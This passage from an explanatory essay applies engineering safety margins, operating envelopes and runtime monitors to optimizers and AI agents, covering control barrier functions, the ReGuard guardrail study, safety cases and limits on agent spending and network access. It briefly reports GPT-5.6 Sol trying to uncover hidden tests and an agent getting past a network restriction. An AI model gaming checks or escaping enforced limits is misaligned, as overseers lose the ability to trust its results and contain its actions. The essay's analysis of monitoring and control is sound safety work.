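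The quantilizer works like a safety factor on the rate of harm, because the trusted distribution has to be 1,000 times safer than the result needs to be. Showing with 95 percent confidence that trusted actions cause disaster at most once in a million would take about 3 million of them without a disaster, and few human activities have such a record. Even then, the quantilizer's rate could be as high as one in 1,000, which may be too high for an agent that makes thousands of choices.

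A sequence of choices can be riskier than that suggests. Suppose a disaster requires two particular steps in a row, and people take each step once in 1,000 times for unrelated reasons, so they cause the disaster about once in a million attempts. If both steps score well, a quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take both every time. The bound still holds if the quantilizer ranks whole plans, but that requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

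The bound also depends on harm never being negative. If human traders sometimes push a market up and sometimes down, with no net effect on average, a quantilizer might choose only the trades that push it down. The bound doesn't limit that net effect, so the designer would have to count the damage from each trade without subtracting the benefits of others.

With *q* at 0.001, the agent gets roughly the benefit of choosing the best of 1,000 trusted samples. That may be enough for a routine task, but it would help little with a problem whose solution a person would almost never stumble on. Solving such problems is one of the main reasons for wanting a powerful optimizer.

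### Hard constraints

Defenders of margins can reply that a margin could be a hard constraint instead of part of the score. The optimizer would then have to discard any option that violates it, however well that option scores.

A hard constraint on the safety factor does stop the optimizer from trading safety for weight or profit. But every fitting in the example met its constraint, because the constraint applied to the predicted factor and the prediction was wrong. A hard constraint is much stronger if it applies to a physical limit that holds even when the optimizer's predictions are wrong. For example, a program running a laboratory can't release more nitrogen than the laboratory holds.

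If higher pressure means more output, an optimizer will run a pipe at its pressure limit all the time, while a human operator might stay well below it out of habit. Suppose the limit is 100 bar and the sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 bar. An operator who keeps the reading at 90 bar has about a 3 in 10 million chance of being over the limit at a given moment, while an optimizer that keeps it at 100 bar is over the limit half the time.

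Engineers can correct for this by lowering the permitted reading. Lowering it to about 93.8 bar reduces the chance of being over the limit to 1 in 1,000. They need to make this correction for every limit, because an optimizer will often push against several at once. A plant that ran for decades near the middle of its envelope provides little evidence about how it behaves when pressure, temperature and flow are all at their maximum, so its record could make the whole envelope look better tested than it is.

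### Searching for failures

Engineers can also use optimizers to find weaknesses in a design. For example, one program can find the worst dent in a cylinder, and another can then find the lightest cylinder that survives it. Engineers have used optimization that includes imperfections to design cylinders with wavy walls, which are much less sensitive to dents. Control engineers can similarly use the small-gain condition to maximize the model error that a control loop tolerates.

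A physical test is an even stronger check. If an engineer builds the winner among 10 million fittings and pulls it until it breaks, it fails at about 98 kN, and she rejects it. One test is enough to check the result of the whole search because the testing machine doesn't share the model's errors. This is probably the best reply to the original argument, at least for things that are cheap to build and break.

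A second computer model with independent errors is nearly as good if the engineer uses it once. A fitting with a true factor of 0.98 would almost never pass it at 1.5. But if the program can keep submitting candidates until one passes, the second model becomes part of the selection. A fitting with a true factor of 1.2 passes whenever the second model overestimates its strength by at least 25 percent, which happens about once in 160 submissions. The engineer has to limit the number of submissions or hide the check, and GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to uncover hidden tests suggest that hiding it may not be easy.

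Searching a model for failures also finds only those the model can represent. No search through the static wind loads at Tacoma would have found flutter. Even the physical test has a similar weakness, since pulling a new fitting until it breaks does not reveal fatigue.

### Larger factors

The simplest response is to raise the required factor, which works well if the errors are normally distributed. If the predicted factor had to be 2.3 instead of 1.5, the fitting chosen from 10 million would have a true factor of about 1.5. For a trillion fittings, the required prediction rises only to about 2.57. The fittings would be heavier, but no search of a realistic size would eliminate the margin.

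As with the machined pin's chance of failing, the result depends on the shape of the distribution. If the chance of an overestimate larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*³, a thousandfold increase in candidates makes the largest overestimate ten times as big. An overestimate of 39 percent among 10,000 candidates would grow to nearly 390 percent among 10 million, and the true safety factor would be about 0.3. Overestimates that large are possible if the model leaves out a mechanism such as buckling, because a design can be strong in every way the model calculates and still collapse under a small load.

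A larger factor would be enough against any optimizer if the engineer could prove a limit on how much the model overestimates strength. If that limit were 50 percent, a predicted factor of 2.25 would guarantee a true factor of at least 1.5, however many candidates the program compared. Ordinary testing doesn't provide such a limit. If she broke 1,000 fittings chosen at random, the largest overestimate she found would probably be about a third, but the program could still find a fitting whose strength the model overestimates by more than half.

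## Operating limits around AI controllers and AI agents

Engineers who cannot bound the errors in an optimizer's model can sometimes bound the optimizer's actions instead. A runtime monitor checks each action before it takes effect and applies the same check whether a person, a formula or a neural network chose the action.

### Checking one action at a time

The monitor consists of a checker and a backup controller, which engineers keep simple enough to trust. They surround an untrusted controller that does most of the work. Several times a second, the system goes through three steps:

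1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The checker predicts where that action would lead, and whether the backup could still respect the limit from there.
3. If the backup could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup acts instead.

The system has to start in a state from which the backup can keep it within the limit. If the predictions are right, every approved action then leads to another such state, so the backup never takes over too late.

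Suppose a self-driving car is traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles an hour) toward a stopped truck. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. If *v* is the speed and *b* is how quickly the brakes slow the car, then

stopping distance = 0.5 × *v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *b*)

With braking of 6 meters per second squared (m/s²), the car needs 10 + 33 = 43 meters. If the engineer assumes only 4 m/s², it needs 10 + 50 = 60 meters. Real braking depends on the rubber, tread, temperature, load and water on the road, but the checker needs no tire model, only a braking rate that the car will always reach or exceed. The guarantee holds even with worn tires in the rain, as long as the car can still brake at 4 m/s².

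Suppose the checker runs ten times a second and the gap is 63 meters. The controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car would be traveling at 20.2 m/s with 61.0 meters left and would need 61.1 meters to stop, so the checker rejects the proposal. It would have allowed the car to hold its speed, since that leaves 61 meters when the car needs 60. It would not have allowed this a second time, because only 59 meters would be left, so the backup would have started braking with 61 meters to go.

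Under the cautious assumption, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² stops about 17 meters farther from the truck than necessary, and in heavy traffic other drivers will move into that space. An overly optimistic assumption is worse, because the backup brakes too late, as on the icy road in the earlier braking example.

### The barrier condition

A monitor that waits until the last moment brakes hard every time it acts. Engineers can make the limit tighten gradually with a control barrier function, written *h*, which is zero or more wherever the system is safe. For the car, *h* can be the gap minus the stopping distance. The barrier condition is

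rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If α is 1 per second, *h* may shrink by up to 40 meters per second when it is 40 meters, by up to 10 when it is 10, and not at all when it is zero. If the condition always holds, then after *t* seconds *h* is at least its starting value times *e*<sup>−α*t*</sup>, which gets smaller and smaller but never falls below zero.

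For the car at 20 meters per second, with braking of 4 m/s² and acceleration *a*, the rate of change of *h* is −20 − 5.5 × *a*. Putting this into the condition gives the limits below.

| Gap to the truck | *h* | What the condition permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 40 meters | Speeding up by at most 3.6 m/s² |
| 80 meters | 20 meters | Holding speed, at most |
| 70 meters | 10 meters | Braking by at least 1.8 m/s² |
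| 60 meters | 0 | Braking by at least 3.6 m/s² |

The braking required at 60 meters is within the 4 m/s² that the engineer assumed, and the same is true at any other speed. A barrier condition works only if the machine can do what the condition requires. A common design picks the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed, so if the controller proposes holding the car's speed at 70 meters, the car brakes gently instead of making an emergency stop. The example treats the half-second delay as a fixed reserve and otherwise assumes the brakes respond immediately. A real design would also have to predict what the car does during the delay.

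A simple formula gives *h* for a car approaching a truck. For most machines nobody has such a formula, so engineers compute *h* numerically or train a neural network to estimate it, and the estimate has errors of its own.

### What the checker can see

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes monitors that work without AI from monitors that rely on it. A self-driving car's monitor must locate other vehicles, just as the car's controller must, and may need AI to do so. An unmanned aircraft, however, may be safe as long as it stays inside a marked block of airspace. Conventional navigation can check its position and conventional guidance can turn it back, so safety depends little on the AI pilot's reliability. Industry guidance for unmanned aircraft already endorses this arrangement. Designers can sometimes change the task to make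 such a monitor possible, for example by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track.

A car on a public road is harder to protect this way, because recognizing pedestrians and other vehicles usually takes machine learning. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unspecified object, a vehicle again and a bicycle, and because the label kept changing, it never predicted where she was heading. Even a flawless checker that relied on the same perception software would have had no predicted path for her to check the car's motion against.

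One remedy is a simple automatic braking system that uses no AI. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only some of the hazards, since one study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposing argument that the cause of an emergency hardly matters in the last second, because the car can only brake or swerve. A reactor's pressure trip is based on the same reasoning, which works well for braking but less well for swerving, because the monitor would have to know what is beside the car.

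Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a layered design borrowed from nuclear plants. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it inside an envelope, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if the others fail. In a car, the main AI would drive, a different AI system would watch for danger, and simple emergency braking would remain as the last resort. Nobody would have to prove the middle layer reliable, because its purpose is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

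### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can change how it handles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI pilots in real dogfights. In a simulated contest DARPA held in 2020, a program by the company Heron Systems had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks at close range, which human pilots are not allowed to practice because of the risk of collision.

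On the real airplane, the X-62A, the developers had to keep the AI pilots within the safety rules for training flights. Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off, and the airplane's system could disconnect the experimental software and return control to them if set limits were exceeded. AI pilots first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. DARPA said in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

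The record is encouraging but covers only 21 test flights, by DARPA's count up to that point. Even if none of them had needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could plausibly be as high as one flight in eight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that testing, so the flights did not all test the same version.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while the AI flew it. DARPA started another program on combat between several aircraft at longer range. In 2025 the Air Force began flying two uncrewed fighter prototypes, which have no seat for a safety pilot, so any backup on board has to be software.

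### Cooling Google's data centers

In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported cutting the energy used to cool Google's data centers by up to 40 percent with a system that recommended settings to human operators. In 2018 it let a newer version set the controls itself.

Every five minutes, neural networks took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use. The system discarded any combination whose effect it could not predict confidently or that broke the operators' safety constraints. It sent its choice to the data center, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints. Operators could take back control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules if the connection failed.

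DeepMind also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, accepting that this would reduce the energy savings. Savings rose from about 12 percent when the system started to about 30 percent after some months. DeepMind later worked with the cooling company Trane on two other facilities, and in 2022 reported savings of 9 and 13 percent. By then, former DeepMind engineers had helped found a company, Phaidra, to sell similar controls to industry.

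The companies reported the savings themselves, and their figures do not show how often the local checks rejected a setting. But cooling suits an operating envelope unusually well. The hazard is overheating, which thermometers measure directly. A large building warms slowly enough for a five-minute control cycle, and the old control rules provide a dependable safe state. Few of the jobs that companies now give to AI agents have all of these properties.

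### Where a system may operate

DeepMind's controller did one kind of job in one kind of building. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, use the term to include assumptions about behavior. For example, an analysis of aircraft collision avoidance states how much thrust and what angle of attack each aircraft might use. The fin of Flight 587 broke outside such a domain because the designers had assumed that a pilot would push the rudder pedal only once.

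A self-driving car's operating domain might be freeways in daylight. The car has to recognize when it has left that domain, which can itself be a hard perception problem. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest splitting the domain into small pieces, each with its own simple monitor. In slow traffic, radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a highway, a monitor could use cameras to detect problems farther ahead and slow the car early.

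A domain is much harder to write for a general-purpose AI model, which might plan a voyage or write software. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces the difficulty to two traditions of safety work. Downstream safety is traditional engineering, which judges a product where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail resident, while the same robot in a factory may mostly need a way for maintenance workers to disable it before they come near. Upstream safety examines the model before anyone has chosen a use, for instance by checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

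The two traditions can judge the same failure rate very differently. Downstream engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while in tests of AI models, tens of percent of attempts to get around the safeguards have succeeded. McDermid and colleagues point out that such a rate could still be acceptable, depending on how the model is used. Frequent failures are harmless if the model can only suggest recipes, but dangerous if it can order chemicals.

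One proposal is for upstream tests to give downstream engineers a list of the ways a model tends to fail, which they could look for in each use. For example, if a driving model handles unfamiliar conditions badly, engineers could check whether French and German road signs differ enough to matter. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this systematically. Until someone does, a company that deploys a general agent has to set limits without knowing most of the situations the agent will meet.

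### A guardrail that recovers

The guardrails developers put around language models are usually classifiers that block harmful requests or answers. Blocking is a poor backup for an agent steering a car, and in a conversation it can come too late. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with food. The chatbot's advice to take any bowl sounds harmless, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave.

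The same two researchers were among the authors when Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail on the pattern of the runtime monitor. They start from a margin, such as the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle, and define

safety value = the largest possible value, over all ways of acting from now on, of the smallest margin ever reached

If the value is negative, the car will crash whatever it does. For the car approaching the truck, the safety value equals *h*. With a gap of 55 meters and braking of 4 m/s², both are −5 meters.

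No formula gives this value for an agent that reads and writes text, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, with about a billion parameters, to estimate it. ReGuard learned from the outcomes of simulated actions, such as collisions, and serves as both the checker and the backup.

In the first of three simulated tests, ReGuard read text descriptions of a road with obstacles and steered a car past them.

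| System steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that sees the simulator's exact state | 85.2 percent | 13.2 percent |
| ReGuard | 77.3 percent | 18.8 percent |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5 percent | 59.4 percent |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 percent | 68.2 percent |

The OpenAI models had no training for this task, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so the comparison between the top two rows is more informative. ReGuard came fairly close to what was possible. As a checker, though, it missed many unsafe actions, flagging only 56 percent of those after which its own recovery failed. It overestimated how well it could recover, much as the car's monitor would if an engineer assumed braking of 6 m/s² on a wet road.

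ReGuard also guarded other language models, taking over only when it predicted a failure. The comparison was a classifier, retrained for driving, that only stopped the agent. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the agent, and a real car would have kept moving. Adding a good recovery policy to the classifier hardly helped, because the classifier had learned to recognize actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and by then recovery was often impossible. A checker and a backup that work well separately can therefore fail when combined if the checker doesn't account for how much time the backup needs.

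In the second test, set in an online shop, the agent had to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the small model ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these results. More importantly, a payment card with a $50 limit would have prevented every overspend without any training. The order might not have gone through, but a declined payment is a safe state, and a learned guardrail is most useful where refusing to act is dangerous.

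In the third test, the guardrail gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. The researchers told the guardrail the correct maneuver, so it only had to persuade the driver. When the guardrail stepped in as needed, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent, and 57 percent of the trips still failed.

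Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable signs of harm and a fixed definition of failure. Many agents have neither. Their guardrail, ReGuard, also gives up the simplicity that made the original monitor trustworthy, because an engineer cannot check a billion-parameter network line by line. McDermid and colleagues warn that an AI guard and the AI it monitors may make the same mistake at the same time if they were trained on similar data. ReGuard started from the same model as the smallest agent it guarded.

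### Limits on a conversation

Some harms from AI systems build up over many exchanges. An AI tutor, for example, can slowly become discouraging even though no single remark is cruel. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) proposes treating a conversation as robot engineers treat a moving arm, by defining a set of safe states and permitting only actions that keep the conversation inside it, whatever the user does next. The paper stresses that a classifier can detect a violation without preventing it, so something must also restrict what the model can do.

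In the Grounded Observer design, one model proposes a reply and an observer scores it before the user sees it. Suppose the user's apparent frustration is scored at 0.82 out of 1, and the rules then require an empathy score of at least 0.50. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29, so the model has to write another. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03, which passes if the designer allows a tolerance of 0.05. After several failed attempts, the system can fall back on a prepared reply.

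They have used versions of the design for small talk, for a robot that helps autistic adults practice conversation at home, and for calming students in public schools. They report the results of those studies elsewhere. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, partly because the empathy score is an estimate, unlike a car's speed, which is a physical quantity that the brakes act on. A reply can score well for empathy and still upset the person reading it.

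The observer also judges mainly the next reply, although it can take the earlier conversation into account. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a user who says nobody would care if he disappeared. A kind suggestion to get some rest might pass every check yet leave him closer to a crisis. As future extensions, they suggest simulating several more turns before approving a reply, and tightening the rules as a conversation nears a boundary, as the barrier condition does. In the braking car, looking ahead is already the checker's main job.

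### Claims that depend on an envelope

Companies increasingly write safety cases for AI systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a type of claim called envelope-constrained. Under this claim, the system is safe inside a validated envelope and, if it leaves, moves to a safe state by halting, doing less or handing over to a person.

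This claim needs separate evidence that the envelope is safe, that something detects when the system leaves it, and that the safe state is reachable and actually safe. Evidence of detection is often missing. Of the 112 studies Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most 10 percent connected their claims to monitoring during use and to decisions about how to respond.

Evidence about an AI model can also go out of date quickly. A business that builds its product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize much of the work on advanced AI for basing safety arguments on tests run on a finished model just before its release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, with testing as only one step.

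Limits outside the model partly avoid this difficulty. Lee and colleagues list claims that a system cannot reach the internet, can run only approved tools, or cannot send commands directly to industrial equipment. If separate hardware or software enforces such a limit, the evidence for it can still hold after the model changes. But a more capable model may find a way around the enforcement that the old one missed, so the limit needs retesting.

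### Candidate limits for general agents

An agent that can browse the web, write and run programs, and send messages has no obvious equivalent of airspeed or pressure. Spending, computing power, rate of actions and network access are plausible substitutes because operators can measure them without knowing what the agent is trying to do. The table shows how well each meets the conditions under which a limit covers unmodeled mechanisms.

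| Limited variable | Does every route to harm pass through it? | Does harm grow steadily with it? | Can a monitor act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Only losses paid from the capped account | Yes | Yes, at each payment |
| Computing power | No | No | Yes |
| Rate of actions | Only if the monitor counts every action | Only if each action does limited harm | Yes |
| Network access | Most harm outside the operator's own systems | No | Yes, if it controls every connection |

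A spending limit is the strongest of these, for much the same reason as a limit on stored nitrogen. An agent with $500 on a prepaid card cannot pay out $600 from it, whether it makes a mistake, falls for a scam or does something nobody has imagined. But the agent could still delete files worth far more than $500, or agree by email to a contract that the company then has to honor. The operator also has to cap the total, because a hundred agents with $500 each can spend $50,000 without any of them exceeding its limit.

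A limit on the rate of actions buys time for people to notice a problem:

harm before anyone intervenes ≤ actions per minute × minutes until someone notices × worst harm per action

If an agent may issue two refunds a minute, each for at most $50, and a supervisor will notice a problem within half an hour, the company can lose at most $3,000. This limit holds whatever the reason for the bad refunds, but it depends on the $50 cap, and many actions have no such cap. For example, one command can erase a database. A single command can also start a program that performs a million operations, so the payment system should count the refunds, rather than a monitor counting the agent's commands.

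Computing power is easy to meter, and capping it limits how many copies of an agent can run and how many options they can compare. This reduces the danger that a long search finds an error in a model. But the harm an action causes has almost nothing to do with how much computing it takes, and sending a password to a stranger takes hardly any. The cap also covers only the operator's machines, so an agent that can rent or break into other computers can escape it.

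Restricting an agent's network access is like putting a reactor in a containment building, because an agent in a closed computer system can affect the outside world only through its connections or the people who read its output. But a permitted connection can carry more than its designer intended. A service that looks up addresses or stores code may also pass messages elsewhere, and one published copy of a stolen file is enough for others to make more. Halving the number of permitted sites therefore doesn't halve the possible harm. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after an agent got past a network restriction.

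All four limits also need a safe state. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave both systems unusable, although stopping one that is writing a report does no harm. An agent may also have started programs that keep running after it stops. As the checker does for the braking car, the operator can ask before each step whether the backup would still work afterward. For example, the monitor could let the agent delete a table of records only if a tested copy exists and someone can restore it. Sending an email or publishing a file cannot be undone this way, so the monitor would have to hold these actions until a person approves them.

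## What depends on slow, human-paced design

Operators who cap an AI agent's spending or restrict its network access have little experience for judging whether the limit is tight enough. Engineers set the limits on aircraft, bridges and reactors over decades of building them, watching them in service and changing them. They worked at that pace mainly because construction and certification take time, not because anyone had judged it safe. But the slow pace may have provided part of the protection, in which case copying the limits alone would not be enough.

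Slow design could protect people in four ways. Each design has time to build a service record before another replaces it. New designs stay close to old ones. Regulators can correct a rule before many more machines depend on it. And operators have time to respond when something goes wrong.

### What a record without failures shows

The Air Corps trusted a factor of 1.5 because airplanes were already flying with it, and code writers calibrate new factors against standing buildings for much the same reason. How much such a record shows is a matter of simple arithmetic. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one that gives a clean record a 5 percent chance:

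(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 3,000 is 1,000 multiplied by 3, which is the rounded natural logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.05. If one of the 3,000 trials does fail, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 630, and she needs about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 1,000.

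Trials count only if they resemble the case in question, so each new kind of design restarts the count. Suppose a company has 600 pumps in the field, all running the same control software. If it keeps one version for two years without a failure, it has 14,400 pump-months of experience and can put the monthly failure rate below 1 in 4,800. If it replaces the software every month, each version has only 600 pump-months behind it, and even with no failures the company can only put the rate below 1 in 200. The pumps may be just as reliable, but the company has much weaker evidence for it.

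In practice an engineer would carry over some of the old record, since most updates change little. Deciding how much to carry over means judging which differences matter, and people get it wrong. In 1846 a British government inspector approved an iron railway bridge over the River Dee, although he disliked that type of bridge. According to a historian whom the engineer Henry Petroski quotes in American Scientist (2004), the inspector virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be successful. The bridge, whose span of almost 100 feet was the longest of its type, collapsed the next year.

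### Flight tests in small steps

Test crews increase a new airplane's speed in steps, starting well inside the predicted envelope. At each speed they shake the wings and tail slightly and measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. They fly faster only if the measurements agree reasonably well with the predictions. If damping is 4.0 percent at 300 knots, 3.4 at 320 and 2.5 at 340, it is falling faster as speed increases. On that trend it would reach zero, where flutter begins, a little before 380 knots. The engineers would stop and investigate even if their calculations had shown safe flight up to 420.

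Stepwise testing can catch an unmodeled mechanism because engineers can notice that damping is falling without knowing why. But there has to be a measurable sign at least one step before the danger. Some kinds of flutter set in within a few knots, so a 20-knot step could carry the airplane past both the warning and the onset of flutter. The crew also needs a way to recover, in this case by slowing to a speed they have already flown.

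### Bridges stretched once too often

Bridge builders also moved in steps, though nobody planned the steps as tests. In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 accidents. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes the five episodes they found in which a well-established type of bridge had failed.

| Bridge | Year | Type | What designers neglected or underrated |
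|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Britain | 1847 | Trussed cast-iron girder | Sideways buckling, made worse by the iron ties |
| Tay, Britain | 1879 | Truss | Force of the wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Motion driven by the wind |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Small imperfections and welding stresses |

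Sibly and Walker concluded that the neglected effect was minor in early bridges of each type and became decisive as the bridges grew. Engineers have long known about such effects. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) recounts Galileo's anecdotes of ships and obelisks that broke after builders scaled them up from smaller successful ones. Doubling every dimension of a beam multiplies its weight by eight but its cross-sectional area by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A beam that uses 5 percent of its strength to support itself would use 50 percent if every dimension were ten times larger.

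Before Tacoma, the wind had moved several suspension bridges, from slight undulations on the Golden Gate Bridge to potentially destructive ones on the Thousand Islands Bridge. Designers did not act on these warnings, and then took a large step toward lighter decks. Tacoma's deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. Sibly and Walker thought that a designer "simply extended the design method once too often", after engineers had forgotten the reasons for their methods and the limits within which they were valid.

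The five episodes came 28 to 33 years apart, about one professional generation. This regularity has attracted more attention than it deserves. Sibly and Walker offered it only as a point for discussion. Petroski used it to speculate that another failure was due around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from towers by straight cables. None had collapsed when he reviewed the prediction in 2004, so he instead counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, that had closed because they swayed alarmingly.

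Writers have been just as flexible about the 2007 collapse of the Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis. Petroski said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". Utne Reader's *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough* includes the collapse in the cycle, but Brady reports that Petroski excludes it because undersized connecting plates caused it. If failures up to seven years early or late count, half of all years fit a 30-year cycle.

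Causes other than overstretching may also explain these failures. Blockley's *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that some form of human error was the dominant reason. The Quebec Bridge fits that account well, since its chief consulting engineer never visited the site. Overstretching explains the Tay Bridge poorly, because none of its spans was longer than those engineers had built before. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* reports that design errors caused 2.6 percent of 503 American bridge failures between 1989 and 2000, while floods and scour caused 53 percent.

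But those percentages count every failure equally. The 503 failures killed 76 people, and the Quebec collapse alone killed 75. The mechanism that Sibly and Walker described is better supported than its timing. The footbridge designers had left out the sideways force of people walking, which had never mattered on stiffer bridges. As the decks began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which increased the motion. Before the Paris bridge opened, engineers tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat, but it still swayed on its first day.

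An AI system that designs bridges could go through as many variations in an afternoon as the profession did in a generation, with no bridge standing long enough between variations to reveal problems such as swaying. It could also jump directly to proportions nobody has built. Operators can forbid large jumps, but they have to choose to, whereas past builders took small steps partly because of cost and caution. Software might, however, fix the forgetting in this pattern, because a design program can check a method's limits every time it uses the method, provided somebody recorded them.

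### Rules that change after accidents

American regulators changed the rudder rule 21 years after Flight 587, and NRC's *Item B-17* describes a similarly long process. In 1978 the agency raised the question of which safety actions nuclear plants should automate instead of leaving to operators. In 1982 its staff estimated that the changes would cost $72 million. In 1995 the staff proposed settling the matter with an industry standard on operator response times, but the agency's advisory committee objected because it could not review the standard's technical basis. The staff closed the question in 2000 without adding a requirement.

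They reasoned that better training, simulators, new emergency procedures and risk studies of each plant had dealt with the problem in the meantime. So plants can become safer while regulators deliberate over a rule. Regulators can also move faster when the danger is specific, as the NRC did when it ordered inspections of reactor vessel heads the year after workers found the hole at Davis-Besse.

Slow repair does less harm if designs change slowly too. An airliner type can stay in service for decades, so what regulators learn from an accident still applies to airplanes flying when the resulting rule comes out. A developer that released a new AI model every two months would release about 126 of them in 21 years. A rule written for the first model might not fit the last, and regulators would have investigated few of the models in between. This delay matters less if the rule limits something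 outside the model, such as how much an agent may spend.

### Half an hour for the operators

Nuclear designers don't rely on people to act in the first minutes of a fault. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and to keep the plant within its safe limits for about 30 minutes without human help. European regulators use the same figure. The IAEA suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

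In a typical analysis, an alarm sounds and the operators must have a cooling system running within 50 minutes, which takes 10 minutes to start. The analyst may not assume that they begin starting it before minute 30, so they finish at minute 40 with 10 minutes to spare. If a study of the task shows that they would need 35 minutes to diagnose the fault, they finish at minute 45. If cooling had to be running by minute 35, the designer would have to automate it. During the first 30 minutes, operators may start safety systems, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

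ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle. It is based on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation, and not on measurements of how long operators take. ONR accepts less time for simple jobs, such as a crane driver stopping the crane. In its 1982 estimate, the NRC also used assumed failure rates of about one in 100 attempts for trained operators under early stress, one in 1,000 for operators later on, and one in 10,000 for automatic controls.

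Once people have taken over, the completion times in a plant's license give them hours or days to make repairs. This arrangement transfers fairly well to AI because its designers assume that people are too slow for the first stage. An agent that takes one action a second takes 1,800 in half an hour, so its operator would need a runtime monitor that can hold the system in a safe state for at least that long without human help. This is hard for an agent that has no safe state, but it does not require slowing the agent down.

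### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

One well-documented example of AI-paced engineering is the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs that has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Sumner (2026) says the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner is an interested party, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used a prerelease version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

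Bun had memory errors, such as using memory after the program had released it. Rust's compiler rejects most such errors in ordinary code. Like a good limited variable, it works without anyone having to list the possible mistakes first. This protection does not cover sections that programmers mark as unsafe, which made up about 4 percent of the new code.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing 1,300 lines a minute at peak. At that rate, they would have produced 39,000 lines in the half hour that a nuclear analyst allows an operator to respond. Reading the million added lines at two seconds each would take a person 23 days without sleep. Sumner read a good deal of the code, but he mostly supervised the process and corrected its instructions when something went wrong.

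Several checks stood in for service experience:

- Bun's existing tests made more than a million individual checks on each main platform, and Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of them.
- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find out how it was wrong.
- A program fed unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times. This led to about 15 proposed fixes.
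- A trial version gave willing users the new code before the official release.

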